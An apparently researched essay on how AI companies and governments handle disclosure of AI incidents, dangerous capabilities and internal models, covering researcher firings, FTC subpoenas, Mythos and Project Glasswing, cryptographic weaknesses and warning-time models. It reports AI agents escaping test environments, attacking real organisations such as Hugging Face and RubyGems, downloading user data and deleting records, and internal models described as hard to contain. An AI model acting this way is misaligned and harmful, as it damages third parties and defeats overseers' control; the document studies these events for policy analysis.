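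The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company began a leak investigation. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher on Signal. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who was helping METR with the breach, as the suspected leaker. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers a week later.

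OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published" but does not describe it, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns and has never fired anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

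The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying which messages it meant. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

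Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI is withholding the necessary evidence. The company's account of Wang's case looks weak, because Wang says OpenAI cited the email access as its reason, while its spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. But the undisclosed breach may be real and serious, and an employer that publishes such details exposes former staff as well as itself.

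The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. Employees who don't know which messages led to Korbak's dismissal can't judge which ones are safe to send. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to shut out independent reviewers. OpenAI has since described a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside, and promised more such work. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

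### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A government agency can require a company to hand over records that the company would not publish. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. The inquiry began that summer. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers past safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question senior executives of both companies under oath, according to Axios.

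The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, which explains its interest in marketing. It can compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's own records, which ChatGPT's users can't do. Its powers apply less clearly to bystanders such as RubyGems, which was not OpenAI's customer and had not relied on its advertising. Records given to the FTC also do not automatically become public, so the inquiry could inform officials without informing users, at least until the agency brings a case or publishes its findings.

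### Whether early disclosure misleads the public

Companies have a legitimate reason to wait before publishing details of an incident. Investigators' first findings are often wrong, and people who read them may never see the correction.

On 30 July, six days after finding its three incidents, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own disposition. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in September, after its researchers reran the model Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted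 evidence selectively and acted recklessly.

In the July post, Anthropic had also reported that the newest of the three models stopped once it realised that its target was real. But when the researchers reran that case, the model usually kept attacking. Anthropic admitted that its claims about what its models believed had been too strong, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis.

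Publishing in haste therefore misled readers, but mainly about why the models had acted as they did. The central facts held up. A later scan of about 481 million records found the same three incidents, the fourth from January, and no others of similar severity. The most serious July case did turn out to be worse than first reported. In September Anthropic disclosed that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and its first account had not mentioned any deletion. Even so, the organisations needed to know in July that someone had been in their systems, and they could act on that without knowing the model's reasoning. Anthropic could have published the facts without trying to explain the models' behaviour.

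OpenAI's early disclosure about the Hugging Face incident did some good, even though it was incomplete. According to Fortune, OpenAI revealed that two models had escaped a test environment. Later reporting, including CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), put the number of agents at roughly 700. The figures are compatible, because many agents can run on one model, but a reader of the first would not have guessed the second. Anthropic started its own search two days after OpenAI's announcement and was notifying the affected organisations by the following Monday. METR's detailed report came out only in late August. If OpenAI had waited for it, those organisations might have gone at least another month without knowing.

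The public can also form mistaken beliefs while a company waits to disclose an incident. In the RubyGems case, security firms had no early account from OpenAI that could have misled them, but they still spent four months looking for the wrong kind of attacker.

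## Withholding dangerous findings and models to protect the public

Companies sometimes withhold information because publishing it would help someone hurt other people, whereas a company that hides a break-in is mostly protecting itself.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for this danger, which he defined as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He thought people easily overlook such risks because they are subtler than physical threats and because most people presume that spreading knowledge is good.

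*Types of information hazards* distinguishes several kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to dangerous facts that are already public. A company that withholds the details of a discovery removes only the data hazard. If it announces that it has found a serious flaw but won't say where, attackers still learn that the flaw is worth looking for.

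The case for protective secrecy rests on four premises:

1. The information would enable serious harm.
2. Few people have it.
3. Others are unlikely to find it soon.
4. Defenders can use the delay to reduce the harm.

If hostile people already have the information, secrecy keeps only their victims ignorant. Secrecy also only postpones the harm if defenders can't use the delay. Defenders need to learn enough to act, but each person the company tells might leak the secret.

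### Coordinated disclosure and rediscovery

Software security has long used a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer. Neither publishes the details until the maintainer has released a patch to fix the flaw. Researchers often set a deadline for publication, because the maintainer might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed.

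This works if the patch arrives before someone else finds the flaw. Suppose that others find it at an average rate of ρ (the Greek letter rho) a year. The chance that it is still unknown to them after t years is:

*exp(−ρt)*

The formula assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every day, however long the flaw has stayed hidden. The average wait is then 1/ρ years. The table uses two illustrative rates, one discovery in ten years and two discoveries a year:

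| Time since the first discovery | Chance still unknown to others, ρ = 0.1 | Chance still unknown to others, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 95% | 37% |
| One year | 90% | 14% |
| Five years | 61% | 0.005% |

A patch that takes a year will probably be in time at the lower rate, but even one that takes six months will probably be late at the higher rate. The real rate also rises as AI models improve and more people get them, so a formula with a constant rate overstates how long secrets last.

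### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* names Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first recipients. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a "differential access" programme, meaning that defenders get a capability before everyone else. Anthropic also withheld the details of the flaws that the model found.

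Outside evidence supports the claim that the model was dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. However, most of those tests measured the ability to build exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a flaw, rather than the ability to find flaws in the first place. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

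The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations reported in May and found 262% more than the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

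If older models could already find many of the flaws, attackers could too, and keeping Mythos Preview from them mainly made it harder to turn those flaws into working attacks. That protection could only be temporary, since a seven-month lead over the trend would have run out around November. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected such capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite companies' restrictions, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

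Defenders struggled to use even those months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of open-source software, who had confirmed patches for 97. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly to give them time to write patches, according to a press report reposted on longform.social. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all findings, and only about one finding in ten had reached a maintainer. Partners may have fixed many more flaws in their own products without announcing it.

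Slow patching is a reason to keep the details secret for longer, since early publication would expose thousands of unpatched flaws. But slow patching also gives other people more time to find those flaws. VulnCheck counted only two findings marked as duplicates, which may mean that other researchers had rarely reported the same flaws. The count doesn't show how often attackers find them, because attackers don't report what they find.

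Many organisations that provide essential services had no access at first. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that power, water, healthcare and communications were missing from the original group. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from those sectors, but did not name them. Organisations outside the group still benefited when a partner fixed software they used. A hospital is safer once Microsoft has patched Windows, but the patch does not protect the specialised program that runs its scanners. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic offered those left out a product that scans code with its publicly available models. It also offered the tools it had built for its partners to trusted security teams that asked for them.

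Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that by late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The first partners' eight-week head start was a substantial part of the time available to a water company that got the model in June or never got it.

### Whether restricted release is marketing

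A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its results without seeing the details. A commentator quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* also suspected hype because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Anthropic had a financial motive too. Axios reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

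The independent tests partly answer this objection by supporting Anthropic's claim about building exploits, but Epoch AI's doubts about finding flaws give Schneier some support. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, put the odds that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

Restricted access also protects a developer from copying. Copying a model by distillation requires a large number of its answers, and a developer can watch 50 known partners much more easily than millions of strangers. The US National Security Agency's *News & Highlights* page carries a September 2026 warning from US agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic therefore had a reason to restrict Mythos Preview even if the model had posed no danger to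 the public, but secrecy meant to preserve a lead needs a different justification from public safety.

The danger could be real even if Anthropic also had a selfish motive. If Anthropic had cared only about its lead, it could have kept the model entirely to itself. Instead, it gave access to Google, a direct competitor, and later released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters. Marketing may still have been a motive for both choices, since the partners were also valuable customers. Schneier's complaint about missing details holds even if the restriction was justified, because Anthropic could keep the model away from attackers and still publish more about how it counted the flaws and how many of them older models could have found.

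### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The companies said the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

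They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December US agencies announced that American developers had reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Britain agreed the next day. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use. Some companies also knew more than the public. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed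 but couldn't give all the details yet.

Anthropic had published earlier results of this kind. In July it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys. It makes sense to publish an attack on a proposed scheme and withhold one on cryptography that banks may be using. But the public can't check the December findings and has to trust two companies and the governments they briefed.

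Coordinated disclosure works poorly here because a maintainer can't patch a weakness in the mathematics, so everyone who uses a weak algorithm has to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years. Britain's timetable allows until 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for the rest. Whitehouse considered that sufficient, though he said it would stay under review and that organisations able to move faster should do so. The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said 2031 was too late. An outsider can't judge who is right without knowing what the weaknesses would let an attacker do and how soon others are likely to find them.

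### What people could do with so little information

Most users can do little themselves. Britain advised the public to keep devices up to date and leave the rest to banks, phone makers and browser companies (CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*). Whitehouse said post-quantum cryptography already protected 70% of British internet traffic.

People who run servers have more to do, but they can start without knowing which algorithm is weak. The NSA told them to list every place where they use cryptography and to upgrade to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the upgrade often takes only a change of settings and lets operators combine a post-quantum algorithm with a conventional one. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration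 for National Security Systems* reports that some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, so operators should plan to replace it. Upgrades also can't protect encrypted data that someone has already copied. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA says attackers already store such data in the hope of reading it later. Keeping the weakness secret can only delay them.

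The lack of detail also led people to guess. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, and several news reports connected the NSA's warning with that paper. The companies did not say until 5 December that the weaknesses were unrelated to the paper. One security executive thought the NSA had acted because of a rumour that AI had cracked RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. The Financial Times has since reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

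Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, and its price fell about 18%, from above $59,000 on 2 December to $48,260 two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). The companies' joint statement came a day later, so it can't have caused that fall. The NSA's warning is the more likely cause, although bitcoin had already lost more than 23% in November. IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Dives Below $51,000 After NSA Encryption Warning* reports that shares in Cloudflare and other security companies rose, so Prince's firm stood to gain from the alarm he was helping to raise.

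Bitcoin also has nobody who can order an upgrade. Its owners have to agree on new rules and move their coins, which is difficult when nobody will tell them how urgent it is. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the rival network Ethereum, complained of having to make decisions based on "whisper networks". He wrote that as long as Ethereum stays on elliptic curves, its security depends on trusting AI companies not to hide attacks.

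### What two separate discoveries suggest

The most useful clue to the rate of rediscovery, ρ, is that two companies separately found weaknesses within "recent months". Suppose they found the same one. The chance of a second discovery within six months of the first would be *1 − exp(−0.05)*, or about 5%, if ρ were 0.1 per year, and *1 − exp(−1)*, or about 63%, if ρ were 2. A second discovery that soon is about 13 times as likely at the higher rate, so it would be evidence for that rate.

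OpenAI and Anthropic did not say that they had found the same weaknesses, and without exact dates outsiders cannot calculate the interval between their discoveries. The companies also have similar models and may have heard of each other's progress, so one might repeat the other's discovery much sooner than a criminal group or a foreign laboratory could.

Different weaknesses would not be much more reassuring, because they would suggest that current models can find several, and an attacker may need only one. If there were ten, and others found each at a rate of 0.1 a year, the combined rate would be one a year. The chance that all ten stayed hidden for a year would then be 37%, compared with 90% for a single weakness.

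The announcements may have raised the rate, because other researchers now know that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. When someone on X asked Prince what was affected, he replied that they should assume "anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora in *Digital security*. That answer helps operators decide what to replace first, but it also helps attackers decide where to look. Complete silence would have avoided this attention hazard but left most operators with no new reason to hurry.

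The US government has also tried to slow the research that produces dangerous findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report summarised by The Block. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), read the joint statement as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic were still running tests. A pause makes these companies less likely to find further weaknesses that could leak, but it doesn't stop researchers elsewhere, and it could leave defenders unaware of a weakness that someone else has already found. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and he expects foreign AI companies to do the research that American ones can't.

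## Governments planning without knowing what AI companies have

In December 2026 the US and British governments could warn people about weak cryptography because two companies had told US officials what their unreleased models had found. Officials who plan for other AI-enabled attacks often have less information, because the companies with the strongest models mostly choose when to tell a government about a new capability.

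### What a security planner needs to know

A security planner, such as an official who decides how soon hospitals must replace old software, needs to know what AI can do now, who else will have those capabilities and when, and how long it takes to build a defence.

What AI can do now depends most on internal models, because the strongest models in existence are usually ones that companies have not yet released. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. It estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles at least every eight months. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its released one, it could therefore complete tasks at least this many times as long:

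*2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7*

Planners can partly work out who will get a capability, and when, by testing released models. Criminals can run an open-weight model without its developer's filters, so planners need to know how long such models take to catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this delay "preparation time". In mid-2026 the institute found that the best open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. Both measurements start when a company releases a model, so they leave out the time the company had it before release.

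How long a defence takes depends mainly on the defenders. Britain gives some organisations until 2035 to replace their cryptography, while a web browser can update itself overnight. Even an overnight update may be too slow. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Planners can study such delays without a company's help, but they still need to know which capability is coming to decide which defence to start on.

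Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior national security experts for OpenAI. They concluded that governments need better information from AI developers, much as Cold War planners needed technical advice from nuclear scientists to understand deterrence.

### How long the strongest models stay inside companies

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) argued that the US government was watching the wrong models. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Delaney and Acharya approved of the safety testing that takes up part of this time, but pointed out that abilities useful for hacking or designing biological weapons appear in internal models first. Their main example was an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.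 OpenAI had just released GPT-5 but planned to hold the Olympiad model back for months.

They expected companies to keep more models to themselves as AI became better at AI research. A company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. Governments would then hear least about the models they most need to understand.

Internal models are also worth stealing, because a foreign government that steals a newly trained model catches up at once instead of staying months behind by copying released ones. Delaney and Acharya doubted that companies could prevent such theft. Google had described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and only the fifth is meant to stop the world's most elite attackers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least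 52 of xAI's internal models.

Their evidence shows that companies hold models back, but not how far ahead those models are. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of released ones in early 2026, but does not show how it reached that figure. Individual cases vary. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and announced it six weeks later.

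OpenAI's mathematics models of 2026 show that a company can announce a capability long before it releases the model. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful internal model had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Later that month, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October, it published 722 manuscripts and said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

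Governments learned quickly that OpenAI had a model much better at mathematics than any it sold. But a proof about fluids doesn't show how well the same model can hack a power company, and OpenAI had more reason to advertise the model's skill at mathematics than at hacking.

By November the gap seemed to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't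 make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into months. But if companies do stop releasing their strongest models, planners will lose their main way of eventually finding out what those models can do.

### How much warning defenders get

Suppose that in January 2027 a company's internal model becomes able to take over a hospital's network without human help. The company releases the model, with filters, in July 2027. Downloadable models match it in January 2028, and from then on anyone can use the capability without filters. The warning defenders get is:

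*warning time = date attackers get the capability − date defenders learn of it*

The table compares a company that tells defenders in January with one that says nothing until release. It includes two ways attackers might not have to wait for a downloadable model.

| How attackers get the capability | When | Warning if told in January 2027 | Warning if told in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable models match it | January 2028 | 12 months | 6 months |
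| They get past the released model's filters | July 2027 | 6 months | None |
| They steal the internal model | March 2027 | 2 months | None: defenders learn four months after the theft |

Whether six extra months matter depends on how long the defence takes. If hospitals need nine months, an early warning lets them finish in October 2027, three months before the downloadable models arrive. If they learn of the capability in July, they finish in April 2028, three months too late. The early warning would make no difference if the defence took two months, because it would be ready before the downloadable models arrive anyway, or if it took three years, because it would be late anyway.

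If a thief stole the model in March, hospitals warned in January would still be exposed to attack for seven months, until they finished preparing in October. Hospitals warned in July would be exposed for 13 months. The January warning would therefore shorten the exposure by six months, and it would let the government help protect the model before anyone stole it. The thief would also have a better model than the defenders could use, because the company had not released it to them.

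Each month earlier that the company warns defenders gives them one more month to prepare. Six months is a generous assumption. The America First Policy Institute estimated a two-month lead, which would give defenders two extra months. If the company never released or announced the model, defenders might not learn of the capability until downloadable models matched it in January 2028, so an early warning would give them an extra year.

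Early warnings can also leak, and a company can't warn thousands of hospitals without in effect telling attackers what to work towards.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use, because a wide gap between internal and public models lets AI advance faster than society can understand it and react. On this view, Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. In the example, a January release would let attackers try to get past the model's filters on the day hospitals first heard of it. A private warning avoids that problem but does less to prepare everyone else, since few people would see what the model can do.

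### What the US government can see

The US government tests some AI models before release, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk dates CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

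On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for government access to models with strong hacking abilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials have not published the framework for this access. Tech Policy Press reports that the order calls the framework voluntary and rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

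If the company in the example had no trusted partners and released the model straight to the public, 30 days' early access would let officials see it in June. They would learn of the capability one month before the public, but five months after the company reached it.

The America First Policy Institute calls the remaining gap the "undisclosed-models loophole". The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they never begin for a model that a company keeps to itself. The order provides for developers to consult the government about models "under development", but the institute found it unclear whether that includes testing, or at what stage. It also argued that officials have no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

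The government's export controls had a similar gap. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The department's letter reportedly named only those two models. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor, which the controls did not cover, later that month. Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore have been free to use a stronger model than the two they were barred from using.

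State laws require little more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found in August 2026 that companies have no legal duty to disclose most information about how they use internal models in research. California and New York require companies to publish safety frameworks that also apply to internal models. But IFP concluded that neither state's law would have forced OpenAI to disclose that its models, including an internal one, broke into Hugging Face.

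The America First Policy Institute proposes instead that a duty to disclose begin when any model, finished or not, matches or beats the company's previous best on the government's classified tests. Officials could then invite companies to share such models under the existing framework, or the president could require them to. A third option is regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what the best internal models can do and how much computing power they use.

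Access to the model itself lets agencies repair their own systems, but it also creates another place from which someone could steal the model. A monthly report exposes much less, but officials would have to rely on the company's own tests. Reports could still have given the planner in the example nearly all of the extra six months.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes alliance signed a public warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

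The agencies wrote about the industry's expectations rather than their own, so the evidence that the pace surprised them comes from officials who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Chinese and Japanese developers had come closer to the leading American models than intelligence agencies expected, and had done so faster. GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one leaderboard at about a fifth of the cost. The Japanese company Sakana AI claimed to match Mythos by switching between publicly available models.

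The agencies seem to have misjudged how soon others would catch up rather than what American companies had. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reports that US intelligence agencies had early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and that Anthropic staff were working with the NSA. Better access to American internal models would not have corrected the mistake on its own. Chinese developers can also keep models to themselves, and Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that their unreleased models might be very good. An American disclosure rule can't cover those models, which is one reason IFP wants intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese AI companies.

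The Five Eyes warning about new AI models gave readers little to plan with. Satter (2026), in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, found it light on details and noted that it mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching software quickly. A hospital could not tell from it which attacks to expect or when. One of the agencies that signed it had taken a more concrete step earlier that month by cutting the time US government bodies have to deal with serious flaws to three days.

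### Planning for too little or too much

A planner who doesn't know what AI companies have can overestimate or underestimate it. The retired US general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

Planners who underestimate AI start their defences too late, and this does the most harm where equipment takes decades to build. Pruet and colleagues give the example of submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy can't find them. If AI made research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030, navies would face a century's worth of progress by 2040. By then, the last of the 12 new American missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The speed-up is hypothetical, but a government that waited for proof would already have paid for the submarines.

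Planners who overestimate AI waste money and may take useful tools away from defenders. The June export controls led Anthropic to cut off everyone, including trusted partners who were using its models for defence, and the first partners regained access only after two weeks. Anthropic said the bypass that prompted the controls let users do nothing they couldn't do with weaker models. If that is right, defenders lost a good tool for very little protection, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The officials who imposed the controls had access to the models, so access alone doesn't prevent this kind of error. Overestimating a rival can also start an arms race, as US fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union showed.

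Better information can help a planner decide whether to pay for a defence. Suppose a defence costs $1 billion and prevents a $10 billion loss if a certain capability exists, but is useless if it doesn't. The planner should pay for it if the chance that the capability exists is above 10%.

- At a chance of 30%, the planner pays, and 70% of the time wastes the money. The average waste is *0.7 × $1 billion = $700 million*.
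- At a chance of 5%, the planner does not pay, and 5% of the time suffers a loss that was $9 billion more expensive than the defence. The average cost of that mistake is *0.05 × $9 billion = $450 million*.

In both cases, the planner made the best choice available, and the loss came only from not knowing the truth. The company may have been able to settle the question with a short briefing.

### When companies brief officials voluntarily

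By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken their cryptographic discoveries to the US government first, CAISI had tested unreleased models, and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's strongest models early. Delaney and Acharya's 2025 description of policymakers as "flying blind" was therefore no longer fair.

Voluntary cooperation also has advantages. A company that wants the government's help may hand over a model with its safeguards removed, which a narrowly written law might not require. Trump called off an earlier signing of the executive order because he didn't want to slow the American lead. PBS reports that companies might have found a longer access period too burdensome.

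But the companies decide what is important enough to report. They also can't brief officials on a danger that their own leaders have missed, as OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. A legal duty to report would not solve this second problem by itself, but a required monthly test might.

Companies may also become less willing to cooperate if what they report leads to restrictions. Axios suggested that after the June export controls, American companies might be wary of showing the government their most capable models. The cryptography briefings in December count against that prediction, but the companies had fairly little reason to withhold those findings. The weaknesses threatened their own systems, and reporting them did not obviously put a product at risk. A company that found its next model could disable a power grid would have much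 more to lose by telling the officials who could ban the model.

The hardest problem for a planner is to interpret a company's silence. Let *p* be the chance, in the planner's view, that a company has a dangerous capability, and *r* the chance that it would report one. If the company reports nothing, the chance that it has the capability falls to:

*p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)*

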